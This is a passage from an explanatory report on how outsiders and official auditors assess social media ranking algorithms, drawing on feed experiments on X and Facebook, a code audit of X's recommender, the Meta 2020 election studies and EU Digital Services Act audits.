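Piccardi and colleagues tested a possible mitigation, so their results do not measure the effect of X's own ranking. The team also lacked the access to search all of X for hostile posts to add, so it took them from other participants' feeds.

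The team found no statistically significant effect on engagement and suggested that the change would cost the company little. The evidence for that suggestion is weak. Participants reposted 0.46% of posts when the extension moved hostile posts down, compared with 0.74% in the control group. That is a large relative drop, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from chance. In the invented launch decision, the product team was arguing over 1% of users' time, a difference that an experiment with 727 people is very unlikely to detect.

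Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking in the summer of 2023. They paid US users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed. The researchers analysed this group separately from the rest, so they could measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

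Turning it on made a difference. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine.

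People who had the algorithm turned on moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it.

The accounts that people followed may explain this. Participants who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed shows whatever the followed accounts post. The researchers found that, after the experiment, conservative accounts' share of posts in these participants' chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Some of the algorithm's influence therefore remains after someone turns it off.

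This may also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes in their 2020 experiment with Meta, which only turned the algorithm off. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, a risk assessor who tests a ranking by removing it could miss changes that the ranking has already caused.

Because the researchers worked without X's help, they mostly had to take participants' word that they had kept to the assigned feed, as 85% said they had. X could also have changed its algorithm during those weeks without the researchers knowing. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that the surveys did not measure. Unlike Piccardi and colleagues, the team found no effect on hostility between the parties. The two results are compatible, because Piccardi and colleagues changed the number of hostile posts directly, while this team compared two whole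 feeds that differed in many ways.

### How much outsiders can do without the platform's help

Harpenau and colleagues reviewed published audits of content moderation and self-preferencing (a platform promoting its own products over rivals'). They conclude that useful audits are sometimes possible when access is restricted. A platform's support makes precise, general and causal findings much easier to obtain.

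Their examples suggest that outsiders can usually establish a cause only if they can change one thing at a time, or if events change it for them. In a 2025 study, Shukla and colleagues sent hateful messages through the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch, on a stream they had closed to other users. To test whether the filter relied on slurs, they took messages it had missed and replaced only the words for a group of people with slurs.

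Two studies of Amazon used similar logic. Chen and Tsai (2024) looked at periods when Amazon ran out of a product that another seller still offered, to test whether Amazon recommended the same product less often when someone else was selling it. Farronato and colleagues (2025) hid Amazon's own brands from some shoppers. They hid the same number of randomly chosen products from a second group, in case shoppers reacted simply to having fewer options.

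For many harms, this approach would be illegal or cruel. To test a filter for images of child abuse from outside, a researcher would have to upload such images to a service that people use. Except for the Twitch study, every causal study of moderation in the review relied on a platform's support, the researchers' own model, or a publicly available one. With a platform's help, auditors could use data it has already stored, experiment on a random sample of its users, and inspect a system's intermediate results to find the stage where a problem arises.

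Harpenau and colleagues base their conclusion on selected published studies, so it shows that such audits can work, but not how often they do. The video app is a fairly favourable case for an audit, since sock puppets can linger on sad videos without hurting anyone. Such a test could show that lingering leads to more sad videos, but not whether the cause was the new watch-time weight, an older part of the ranking or the supply of videos.

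### X's code, read backwards

Code might reveal the cause, but researchers rarely get to see it. In 2025, Urman and colleagues reviewed 176 audits of algorithms and found only one, a study of news apps, that had examined source code directly. X is an exception because it published much of its recommender system's code in 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, said anyone interested could now "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". A second major release followed in September 2025.

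Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, audited the 2025 release, which has about 615,000 lines of code, including new connections to Grok, X's language model. They used the AI model Claude to help find definitions and trace references, and verified every claim about the code themselves.

They worked backwards from what users see. First they listed the components that X described as live or recently changed. Then they found the code that assembles the finished timeline and traced each component back to the source of its data. They also checked reachability, meaning whether the pipeline that builds the timeline ever calls a piece of code, and set aside code that it never calls. Each trace ended either in code they could read or at something missing from the release, which they call a dead-end.

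They sorted the components into four levels of inspectability:

- **Fully inspectable:** the release contains both the logic and its values. One example is the formula that converts an account's reputation into a score from 0 to 100.
- **Parameter-dependent:** the logic is public, but X sets the values elsewhere. The code multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author, for example, but X can override that number.
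- **Interface only:** the public code calls an outside service or model and uses the answer. It receives Grok's labels for a post in this way.
- **Opaque:** the release contains only a name. The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed, is one such case.

### The path of one reply

Bekavac and Mayer then traced one reply through the system. The reply's author has a blue checkmark, which X sells as part of a subscription, and the viewer does not follow the author.

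1. **Retrieval.** X collects some 1,700 candidate posts for a timeline. The reply arrives through a service that merges about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. Settings outside the code determine which sources run and how many posts each one supplies.
2. **First filters.** The system drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate, or something the viewer has already seen. These rules are fully inspectable.
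3. **Added information.** Outside services supply the author's checkmark status, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has enabled them, Grok's labels.
4. **Ranking.** An unpublished model called Navi predicts the chances of 15 kinds of engagement, and the system adds these up using weights that X sets elsewhere. By default it then multiplies the result by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. That leaves 0.5625 of the original score.
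5. **Later filters.** If X has enabled them, four filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violent. The code for removing a labelled post is public, but Grok's reasons for the label are not.
6. **Assembly.** The system combines the ranked posts with advertisements and about twenty other kinds of item. One of these, a video carousel, depends on a product whose code is missing.

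A reader of the code can therefore confirm that the release includes a 48-hour limit, but cannot tell whether the reply would appear first or nine hundredth.

### Thirty weights of zero

The release names 30 weights for the ranking formula and gives each a default value of 0.0. Those values would give every post a base score of zero, so X must use others when the system runs. The values X chooses can change which of two posts ranks higher. In an invented example, Post A has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while Post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply.

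| Weight of a like | Weight of a reply | Score of A | Score of B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 | 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 | A |
| 1 | 27 | 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47 | 0.05 + 0.54 = 0.59 | B |

The code is identical in all three rows. It shows that X's system predicts replies and can reward them, but not how large the reward is. Even the sign is uncertain for 22 of the 30 weights, which the code allows to take any value from −10,000 to 10,000. The ratio of 27 in the last row comes from the first release in 2023. Messing reported in a blog post that the documentation accompanying that release counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. The 2025 release doesn't show whether that is still true.

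Some settings in X's published code turn whole components on or off. Grok's labels and filters are off by default, and so is Phoenix, an alternative ranking model. X can change these settings while the system runs and use different ones for different experiment groups, so the same code may rank two people's feeds differently at the same moment.

### Thirteen missing components

In all, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends in code that the live timeline depends on.

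| Component | What the release lacks | What an auditor cannot determine |
|---|---|---|
| Navi ranking model | The model, its input features and its learned weights | How X scores posts, and how much the checkmark and Grok's labels count |
| Phoenix ranking model | The model and the definitions of its engagement types | Whether and how it ranks posts |
| Interest-similarity scores | The services that supply them, and the on/off setting | How shared interests affect ranking |
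| Account reputation scores | Settings and data for the calculation | How reputation affects ranking |
| Grok's labelling system | The prompts, the model and the code that stores its labels | How Grok labels a post |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | The full set, including the political categories | What each label means |
| Grok's topic categories | The identifiers, which X has redacted | Which topic a score refers to |
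| Table of evergreen posts | The process that fills it | What makes a post evergreen |
| Index of evergreen videos | The process that fills it | Which videos X can retrieve regardless of age |
| Gold, grey and legacy checkmarks | The system that assigns them | How accounts qualify |
| Video product behind the carousel | All of its code | How X selects, filters and ranks these videos |
| The 30 ranking weights | The values in use | Which kinds of engagement X rewards |
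| On/off settings for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen posts and logging | The values in use | Which components run at all |

Three of the 13 are parameter-dependent, six are interface only and four are opaque. The gaps affect the most important decisions because they include the models that score posts, the weights that combine their predictions and the labels that can get a post removed.

X has legitimate reasons to withhold some of this. Competitors could copy its models, and spammers who knew exactly what triggered a filter could avoid it. But outsiders cannot tell from the release whether these reasons justify a particular omission.

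### Code that could mislead an auditor

X rebuilt the algorithmic feed in 2025, but the release still contains three pipelines from 2023 that the new feed never calls. Their files refer to 36 settings that the current release does not define. Bekavac and Mayer found definitions for all 36 in the July 2023 version. An auditor who only searched for undefined settings would add these 36 false entries to the 13 real ones. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that they would have made this mistake without the reachability check.

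Some of these remnants would interest a journalist or regulator. They include 17 engagement weights from the old ranking model, filters against posts from "competitor" accounts, and a rule that helped posts by verified authors reach people who did not follow them. Someone who found that rule might report that X still applies it, even though the new feed does not use it.

Outsiders also can't safely conclude that paying for a checkmark no longer helps. The first release, in 2023, multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Those multipliers are gone, but checkmark status is still an input to Navi, which may have learned to raise or lower scores because of it. The European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for the checkmark's deceptive design, but the decision did not concern ranking. To measure the checkmark's effect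 on scores, a researcher would need access to X's internal systems to compare Navi's scores for the same posts with the checkmark switched on and off.

A component can also run without affecting the ranking. If enabled, Grok labels posts by political leaning, such as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this, since no filter or ranking component uses the label. But when logging is on, the system records how many posts with each label it has shown to each viewer. Services outside the release could use those records for advertising or to profile users, and outsiders cannot tell from the public code whether any do.

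### Putting code and outputs together

Bekavac and Mayer examined code that was not running, so they could not observe how often any mechanism acted or what effect it had. Their snapshot may also be out of date. Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but since then the public repository has had only two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. X separately published a rewritten recommender system in January 2026. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it, because they had already started their analysis and X's help pages still referred to the older code.

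They propose that X publish the settings in use, mark the code that no longer runs, and keep the public version up to date with the live one. They also want it to disclose Grok's prompts and how accurately Grok applies each label. Even then, an auditor could not always reproduce a decision, because a language model may label the same post differently the second time. Auditors would therefore also need the labels that X stores for each post.

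Studies of outputs can fill some gaps in the published code, and auditors can use the code to decide what to test next. Bekavac and Mayer cite an audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, who ran sock-puppet accounts on X during the 2024 presidential election and found that new accounts' default timelines leaned right. Their method could not identify the cause, but the code narrows the search to a few places, such as the sources of posts considered for ranking, the ranking weights, paid checkmarks and evergreen posts.

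Outsiders could test the checkmark's effect on reach, for example, by setting up pairs of similar accounts, buying a subscription for one in each pair, and posting the same harmless content from both. A consistent gap in views would be an estimate of how much the subscription increases an account's reach. The test would not show how much of the gap comes from Navi's treatment of the checkmark and how much comes from readers, who may also pay more attention to posts that have one.

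## Why identical outputs can come from very different internal reviews

Even if outsiders could measure exactly how often a platform shows harmful content, they could not tell from that figure how much harm the platform's safeguards prevent, or whether anyone at the company had ever looked for it. The reason is simple arithmetic, and the studies academics conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election show how much trouble this causes in practice.

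### One measurement, two unknowns

Let p be the prevalence of harmful content without any mitigation, and m the share of harmful views that the mitigation prevents. An outsider can observe only the prevalence that remains, e:

e = p × (1 − m)

Two invented platforms can then look identical from outside.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence without mitigation (p) | 0.2% | 2% |
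| Share of harmful views prevented (m) | 0 | 90% |
| Observed prevalence (e) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Prevalence if the mitigation fails | 0.2% | 2% |

If B's mitigation fails completely, perhaps because an executive switches it off to win back engagement, harmful views on B rise tenfold. Even if it only slips from preventing 90% of harmful views to preventing 80%, harmful views on B double, from 0.2% to 0.4%.

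Auditors can learn just as little about the internal reviews from the observed figure. B's staff may have found a serious problem, tested several remedies and kept the best one, or they may have launched a ranking that promotes harmful posts and relied on a filter to remove them. A's staff may have designed their ranking with great care, or A may host a knitting community whose members rarely post anything harmful, and its staff may never have reviewed the ranking.

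An auditor who learned either p or m could calculate the other. If B disclosed that p was 2%, m would be 1 − 0.2/2, or 90%. The company can estimate p with an A/B experiment that leaves the mitigation off for a small random group of users. If 2% of that group's views were harmful, compared with 0.2% for everyone else, the auditor would know that B depends heavily on a single safeguard.

Such an experiment may underestimate p. If the mitigation slows the spread of harmful posts, people outside the group reshare fewer of them, so people inside it receive fewer too. Switching the mitigation off for everyone could therefore do more damage than the experiment measures.

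Two companies could have the same values of p and m even if one chose its mitigation after a year of tests and the other copied it from a competitor. Only the records of the experiment would show which alternatives the staff tried and whether anyone still checks that the mitigation works.

### What it means to find nothing

In practice auditors measure e from a sample, which can also miss rare harms. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 independent views at random from everything a platform shows and finds nothing harmful. If the true prevalence is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^3000, which drops to 5% when q is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that prevalence is below about 0.1%. On an app with a billion views a day, up to about a million of them could still be harmful.

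Auditors usually collect many views from each account, and views from the same account are not independent. Suppose that 1% of users account for all the exposure and an auditor draws 100 accounts at random. The chance of missing every affected user is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The auditor would need 299 accounts to bring that chance below 5%.

The two problems can combine. Suppose the auditor records 30 views from each of the 100 accounts, again 3,000 in all. The true prevalence is 0.2%, but all the harmful views fall on 1% of users, who view an average amount and for whom one view in five is harmful. About 37% of such audits would find no harmful views. An auditor who treated the views as independent would then report an upper limit of 0.1%, half the true figure, and would believe the risk of such an error was at most 5%.

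A small share of users can account for most of the exposure to deceptive content. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 49 groups of accounts that hid who was running them. Some had political aims, and others used politics to attract clicks for profit. These networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users and 3 million Instagram users in the United States. On Facebook, 1% of active users accounted for 55% of all views of the networks' content. On Instagram, 1% accounted for over 96%, and a random sample of 100 active users would have had a 37% chance of including none of them.

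The researchers worked with Meta, which had data on who saw each post. Earlier studies mostly had to guess at exposure from who followed or mentioned the accounts. But Meta also supplied the list of networks, so the study leaves out any the company never caught.

An outside auditor could find harmful content sooner by imitating the people most likely to be affected, who in this case were older and more conservative than average and spent more time on Facebook. But the auditor could then no longer use the sample to estimate the prevalence of that content for all users.

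### The 2020 feed experiment

The study of deceptive networks is part of a project that Meta and a team of outside academics began in early 2020. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academics and chose 15 others. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Working with Meta's staff let them run experiments on live feeds and analyse exposure across the whole country, which outsiders normally cannot do.

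*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the project's best-known experiment, which tested what happens when people see a chronological feed instead of one ranked by an algorithm. Meta placed invitations at the top of users' Facebook and Instagram feeds in August 2020. Adults who agreed to take part answered up to five surveys and shared data on their activity. The comparison ran from 24 September to 23 December.

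The chronological group spent much less time on both platforms. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that, on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds larger in their feeds than in the ranked feed, while the share of uncivil content was almost half as large. The first result is the same 40.9% difference between the feeds, expressed relative to the ranked feed, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.409) is about 1.69. Yet the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

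Iyer lists several possible reasons for the lack of an effect on attitudes. Three months may be too short to change them. Also, most of the participants' friends kept the ranked feed, so the algorithm still influenced which posts those friends saw and passed on.

Meta drew a broader conclusion from the first four papers. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. The journal *Science*, which had published three of the papers, objected to this reading. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, agreed with the journal and pointed out that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause.

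### The dispute over the emergency measures

Facebook's 63 emergency changes were temporary mitigations. In the model's terms, m changed while the researchers were measuring e. Bagchi and colleagues used a Meta dataset that counts views of links to news articles to estimate a 24% drop in the untrustworthy share. They classified over a thousand news sources with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets for accuracy, and compared views over about a year. The share was lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021. Ratings from another company, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

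A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the chronological feed's untrustworthy share is set at 100, the ranked feed's is about 59, an apparent benefit of 41%. Suppose the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the ranked feed's share would have been about 78, and the algorithm's apparent benefit would have been 22%. If the measures worked only from 3 November, which covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the benefit without them would have been about 32%.

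Neither figure is a real estimate, because the calculation mixes two definitions of untrustworthy content. The chronological group may also have benefited from some of the emergency measures. But the calculation suggests that these measures could explain much of the result without reversing it. The critique applies less directly to the finding on attitudes. Still, the experiment did not test Facebook's usual feed after the election, so nobody knows how the attitudes of people on that feed would have compared with those of the chronological group.

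Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and agreed that readers should not apply the results to other algorithms. They stood by their conclusions and noted their paper's warning that a different ranking system might give different results, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Other critics object in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Both statements can be true, but a general warning about other ranking systems would not have told readers that Facebook had altered this one during the study.

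In an editorial published alongside the critique, *Science* said the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta maintained that it had been open about the measures. When the journal's editor asked Wagner whether the company should have said more, Wagner said "it doesn't do Facebook any favors" when so many people are looking for things it has hidden.

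Another paper from the same project weakens Meta's reply. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) state that the academic co-authors asked Meta for more details of the emergency measures and did not receive them. Although Meta employees were also co-authors, the team had to reconstruct the timeline from public sources, and some details became public only through leaks and journalism.

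The team followed about a billion posts that US adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021, looking closely at large cascades, meaning posts with at least 100 reshares. Between July and the start of December, the number of large cascades fell by about 30%, but the number that began with a post that fact-checkers rated false fell by about 90%. The researchers doubt that people were losing interest in politics during such a bitter election.

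The average size of the false cascades also followed the timeline of emergency measures:

| Period | Emergency measures | Average reshares per large false cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 October | Few | 770 |
| 9 October to 10 December | Many | 495 |
| 10 December to 1 January | Few | 572 |
| After 1 January | Many | 534 |

One would expect this pattern if the measures worked, but it does not prove that they did. The team had no control group, and the number of false cascades had been falling since July, well before the first intense period. González-Bailón and colleagues suspect that Facebook also made important changes that nobody outside the company has documented.

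Bagchi and colleagues and González-Bailón and colleagues disagree about what changed and when. Bagchi and colleagues describe changes to the ranking algorithm that could have had an effect from 3 November. González-Bailón and colleagues date the start of the first intense period more than three weeks earlier. They write that, "as far as we can tell", the rules for ranking the feed did not change much, and they describe the emergency measures as content moderation. That is hard to reconcile with the report by Roose and colleagues that Zuckerberg agreed to give publishers' quality ratings more weight in the ranking.

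Researchers also dispute the effect of that change. González-Bailón and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bandy and Diakopoulos that found it had little effect. Bagchi and colleagues respond that part of that evidence came from only five prominent news outlets. A dated list of the measures, with the results of any A/B tests Facebook ran on them, would settle much of this. Without one, even good researchers with unusually generous access cannot say how much of the calm in Facebook's feeds came from its ordinary ranking.

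### A later experiment with the same baseline

The problem also applies to *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026), a study published by the project. The researchers reduced consenting users' exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Exposure fell by about 70%, but they found no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content.

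Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, gives further details in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). For three months, Meta removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of the nearly 16,000 participants. On Facebook, this removed only about three of the 250 posts a participant saw each day. These sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all such content.

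By comparing the two groups, the researchers could measure how well their own intervention worked. They could not measure the emergency measures in the same way, because Facebook applied those to everyone. If two mitigations work independently, the formula becomes:

e = p × (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂)

Here m₁ is the effect of the emergency measures and m₂ that of the experiment. The experiment gives a value of about 70% for m₂ but none for m₁ or p. Rizoiu makes the same point when he says that the experiment tested extra cleaning on a platform Meta had already scrubbed.

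Rizoiu also objects to how the study measured harmful content. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice, so falsehoods from undetected sources counted as trustworthy. Data from González-Bailón and colleagues suggest such gaps can be large. They applied a similar label to pages, groups and websites, and it covered only about 16,000 of the 114,000 large cascades that began with a post rated false. Individual users had started 89% of the false cascades, and the label seldom applied to them.

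The null result on attitudes means that removing posts from known offenders for three months probably does not change many minds. It does not show that misinformation is harmless to society. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes that occur separately in each individual, but not outcomes such as polarisation across a whole society, where people influence one another. A participant whose feed lost three posts a day still had the same friends, politicians and television channels.

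The low exposure of 2020 may not have lasted. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that the intervention they tested "is no longer possible" there, and that exposure to falsehoods "could increase considerably". Platform B in the invented example faces the same risk, because its low prevalence depends on continued mitigation.

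### What the independent observer saw

Wagner watched the project for three years. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings, conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and the academics' team, and read drafts, emails and governing documents. Hendrix (2023) reports in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that Wagner judged the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking". But he did not consider the project a model for others, because the academics had only "independence by permission". In a commentary quoted by Times Higher Education, he added that this "is not independent at all".

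The academics controlled the research design and the interpretation of the results. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and did not let them design and test new changes to the platform. The academics had turned down temporary jobs at Meta to stay financially independent, so they did not have access to the raw data. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but could not take the data away and explore it themselves.

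Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew. He saw one incident that fitted this description. Meta refused an academic team's request for data on who was connected to whom. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all, since another team on the project had a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether the company had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. He found Meta's researchers keen to help with questions of method.

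The incident matters for any audit that relies on a company's answers. An auditor who does not suspect that a ranking has changed will not ask when it changed, so the company could answer every question honestly and still leave out the most important fact.

### When a platform can recognise the auditor

Outside auditors can avoid relying on staff by querying the system directly, but then they have to assume it responds to them as it does to everyone else. Bagchi and colleagues similarly warn that a company that knew about an experiment could temporarily improve its feed. They do not accuse Meta of doing this, and the election gave Facebook an obvious reason for its emergency measures.

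The same concern applies to audits that a platform officially supports. In *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023) propose that an auditor send the platform a piece of content, such as a job advertisement, and lists of users from different demographic groups. The platform would use its algorithm to score the content's relevance to each user, add random noise to protect users' privacy, and return the distribution of scores for each group. For one fairness test, the auditor would typically need about four times as many users because of the noise, and never more than 6.34 times as many.

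Auditing the algorithm's scores would remove a serious weakness of outside audits. When researchers study who sees an advertisement, differences may come from rival advertisers' bids or users' habits, whereas the scores come straight from the algorithm. But the platform would calculate the scores without sharing the model. The auditor can provably detect a given bias in the scores, but this is useful only if the platform uses the same model to rank real feeds.

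A platform that could recognise an auditor's queries could answer them differently from those of ordinary users. If it recognised all of the auditor's queries, the auditor would learn only how the platform treats auditors. The audit could then find no problems however much harm ordinary users suffered, and collecting more answers would not help.

Partial recognition weakens a guarantee in a way that auditors can calculate. Suppose that a platform recognises a share r of the queries and returns only harmless content in reply. The auditor would then observe:

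observed prevalence = e × (1 − r)

This has the same form as the mitigation formula, but here r reduces only the harm shown to the auditor, not the harm shown to users. If r is one half, 3,000 answers without a harmful item carry as much information as 1,500 answers that were not altered for the auditor, and the upper limit on prevalence doubles from about 0.1% to 0.2%. If the auditor cannot rule out that r is close to 100%, the audit sets no useful limit.

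A platform may also treat auditors differently without meaning to deceive them. For example, its spam defences might restrict automated accounts and so change what a sock-puppet account sees. An auditor can look for such differences by comparing that account's feed with feeds that ordinary users have donated. If they match, special treatment is less likely, at least for the kinds of users who donate.

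Platforms have also obstructed audits openly. Imana and colleagues report that Facebook blocked accounts used for audits, changed its interfaces in ways that broke researchers' tools, and threatened legal action against people who collected its data. Researchers at least know when this happens and can report it.

### Which claims survive without internal access

Direct evidence of a harmful output does not depend on p, m or r. González-Bailón and colleagues describe a video in which a woman complains that poll workers are handing out Sharpie pens to invalidate people's votes. Fact-checkers rated it false and Facebook labelled it, but users reshared it 115,000 times. Facebook carried the video regardless of what its safeguards prevented elsewhere. Similarly, a low average prevalence does not refute an auditor's finding that test accounts received instructions for self-harm. The company can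 dispute whether the accounts behaved like real users, or how often this happens.

Showing that a platform is safe takes much more evidence. The auditor would have to sample enough of the users most at risk, show that the platform treats the test like ordinary use, and find out how much the result depends on safeguards that could fail. Outsiders can partly do the first two, but they usually need the company's experiments for the third.

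Outsiders can sometimes establish a cause, though it can take years. According to Imana and colleagues, researchers first found evidence of biased ad delivery in 2013, but it was 2019 before a team showed that Facebook's algorithm skewed the delivery of job and housing ads by gender and race even when the advertiser had chosen a balanced audience. A 2021 study then ruled out differences in job qualifications as the explanation. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) describes a commentary in which Tucker and Jenny Allen say that testing the effects of a platform's features in the real world generally requires the platform's cooperation, which is rare.

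Internal access does not always reveal why an algorithm behaves as it does. Twitter's own staff found that its algorithm amplified the political right more than the left, but they could not establish why because there were too many other influences. However, they could have run further experiments that were unavailable to outsiders.

Measurements of outputs are weakest as evidence of diligence, and they can overstate or understate it. Suppose Platform B's mitigation prevented 85% of harmful views instead of 90%. Its observed prevalence would be 0.3%, compared with Platform A's 0.2%, although B's staff might have worked hard on the problem while A's had never looked for one. To judge how careful each company was, an auditor would need internal records of what the staff knew and what they did about it, such as those that courts and leaks have occasionally made public.

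## What auditors test in the yearly audits required by EU law

Article 37 of the DSA gives auditors a right to data, premises and answers from staff, so they can obtain such records without a lawsuit or a leak. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and it defines many of the legal terms. In the first round of audits, published at the end of 2024, auditors mostly checked that procedures and settings existed and worked as the company described, and they rarely measured how an algorithm affected users.

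### Appointment and independence

Article 37(3), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, limits the company's choice of auditor. The auditor must have proven expertise and no conflict of interest. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. It must also promise not to sell the company certain other services for 12 months after the audit.

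The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules and gives examples of services that could compromise an auditor's independence, such as advising on internal controls, developing software, moderating content as a subcontractor, or running a one-off test of a moderation system. A firm that audits the company's accounts remains eligible. Several firms can share an audit and pool their expertise, but each must be independent.

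Even under these rules, an auditor may want the platform to hire it again the next year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) warned before the first reports appeared that the habits of traditional audit firms could weaken the law. "Big Four" accounting firms audited seven of the eight social media platforms in the first round, according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting, which is not a Big Four firm.

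### What the company must hand over

The company and the auditor first sign an agreement that lists the obligations to audit, the timetable, the people who will handle data requests and a way to settle disputes. Before the auditor starts work, the company must provide:

- a description of its internal controls (the processes and tests it uses to monitor its own compliance), with present and past measurements;
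- the benchmarks by which it judges whether it complies;
- any analysis it has made of the risk that it breaks the rules;
- an explanation of who makes decisions and how its algorithms interact.

The company must give the auditor access to all necessary data, including personal data, and to its IT systems, testing environments, staff, premises and subcontractors. It may not influence the auditor's choice of methods. The European Commission mentions interviews with engineers and data scientists, and documents on how the company makes decisions. An auditor of the invented Platform B could therefore ask for the experiment that shows how much harmful content users would see without the filter, and for the record of who decided to rely on it.

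Timing limits what an auditor can observe. EY's first audit of YouTube, published as Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), covered 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024. EY signed its contract and began collecting evidence only on 20 February 2024, so it had to reconstruct events from nearly the first six months using records, code and what staff told it.

### Who decides what the law means

Many of the DSA's terms are too vague to serve as audit criteria on their own. Under the Delegated Regulation, the auditor defines the criteria from the company's benchmarks. EY went further in its YouTube report, writing that its professional standards prohibit an auditor from developing its own criteria. EY could accept Google's definitions, accept them and recommend improvements, or find them insufficient.

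This can make an audit circular. Article 34 requires Google to assess systemic risks "diligently", and Google's benchmark for this was that its own risk assessment manual, the "SRA Playbook", sets out a comprehensive method. An auditor who accepts that benchmark is largely checking Google against its own manual.

Holznagel found that when EY audited Facebook, it copied the text of the law as its criteria and added "Management's definition" of a term where Meta had one. Facebook defined "timely" handling of users' complaints as 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting manifestly illegal content as seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour geographical block. EY and Meta had agreed in their contract that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no passage where it did.

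Definitions also differ between platforms. The DSA requires users to have "directly and easily accessible" controls over a recommender system if it offers several options. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, collected the companies' versions:

| Platform | What "directly and easily accessible" means |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Intuitive, reliable and easy-to-find entry points |
| Snapchat | Available to all users |
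| Pinterest | First shown as a pop-up, then reachable with one click |
| TikTok | Redacted |

A control buried three menus deep could pass under Snapchat's definition and would fail under Pinterest's.

Holznagel argues that auditors may use a company's benchmarks to measure compliance but not to interpret the law, because otherwise they would judge compliance with the company's reading of the DSA instead of the DSA itself. The Delegated Regulation partly supports EY, since it provides for a conclusion of "positive with comments" when a company meets its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks about that benchmark. But it does not oblige an auditor to accept a poor definition, and Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the law. FTI showed that an auditor can do more by running readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were in plain language, and by disclosing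 the standard it used.

### Reasonable assurance and sample sizes

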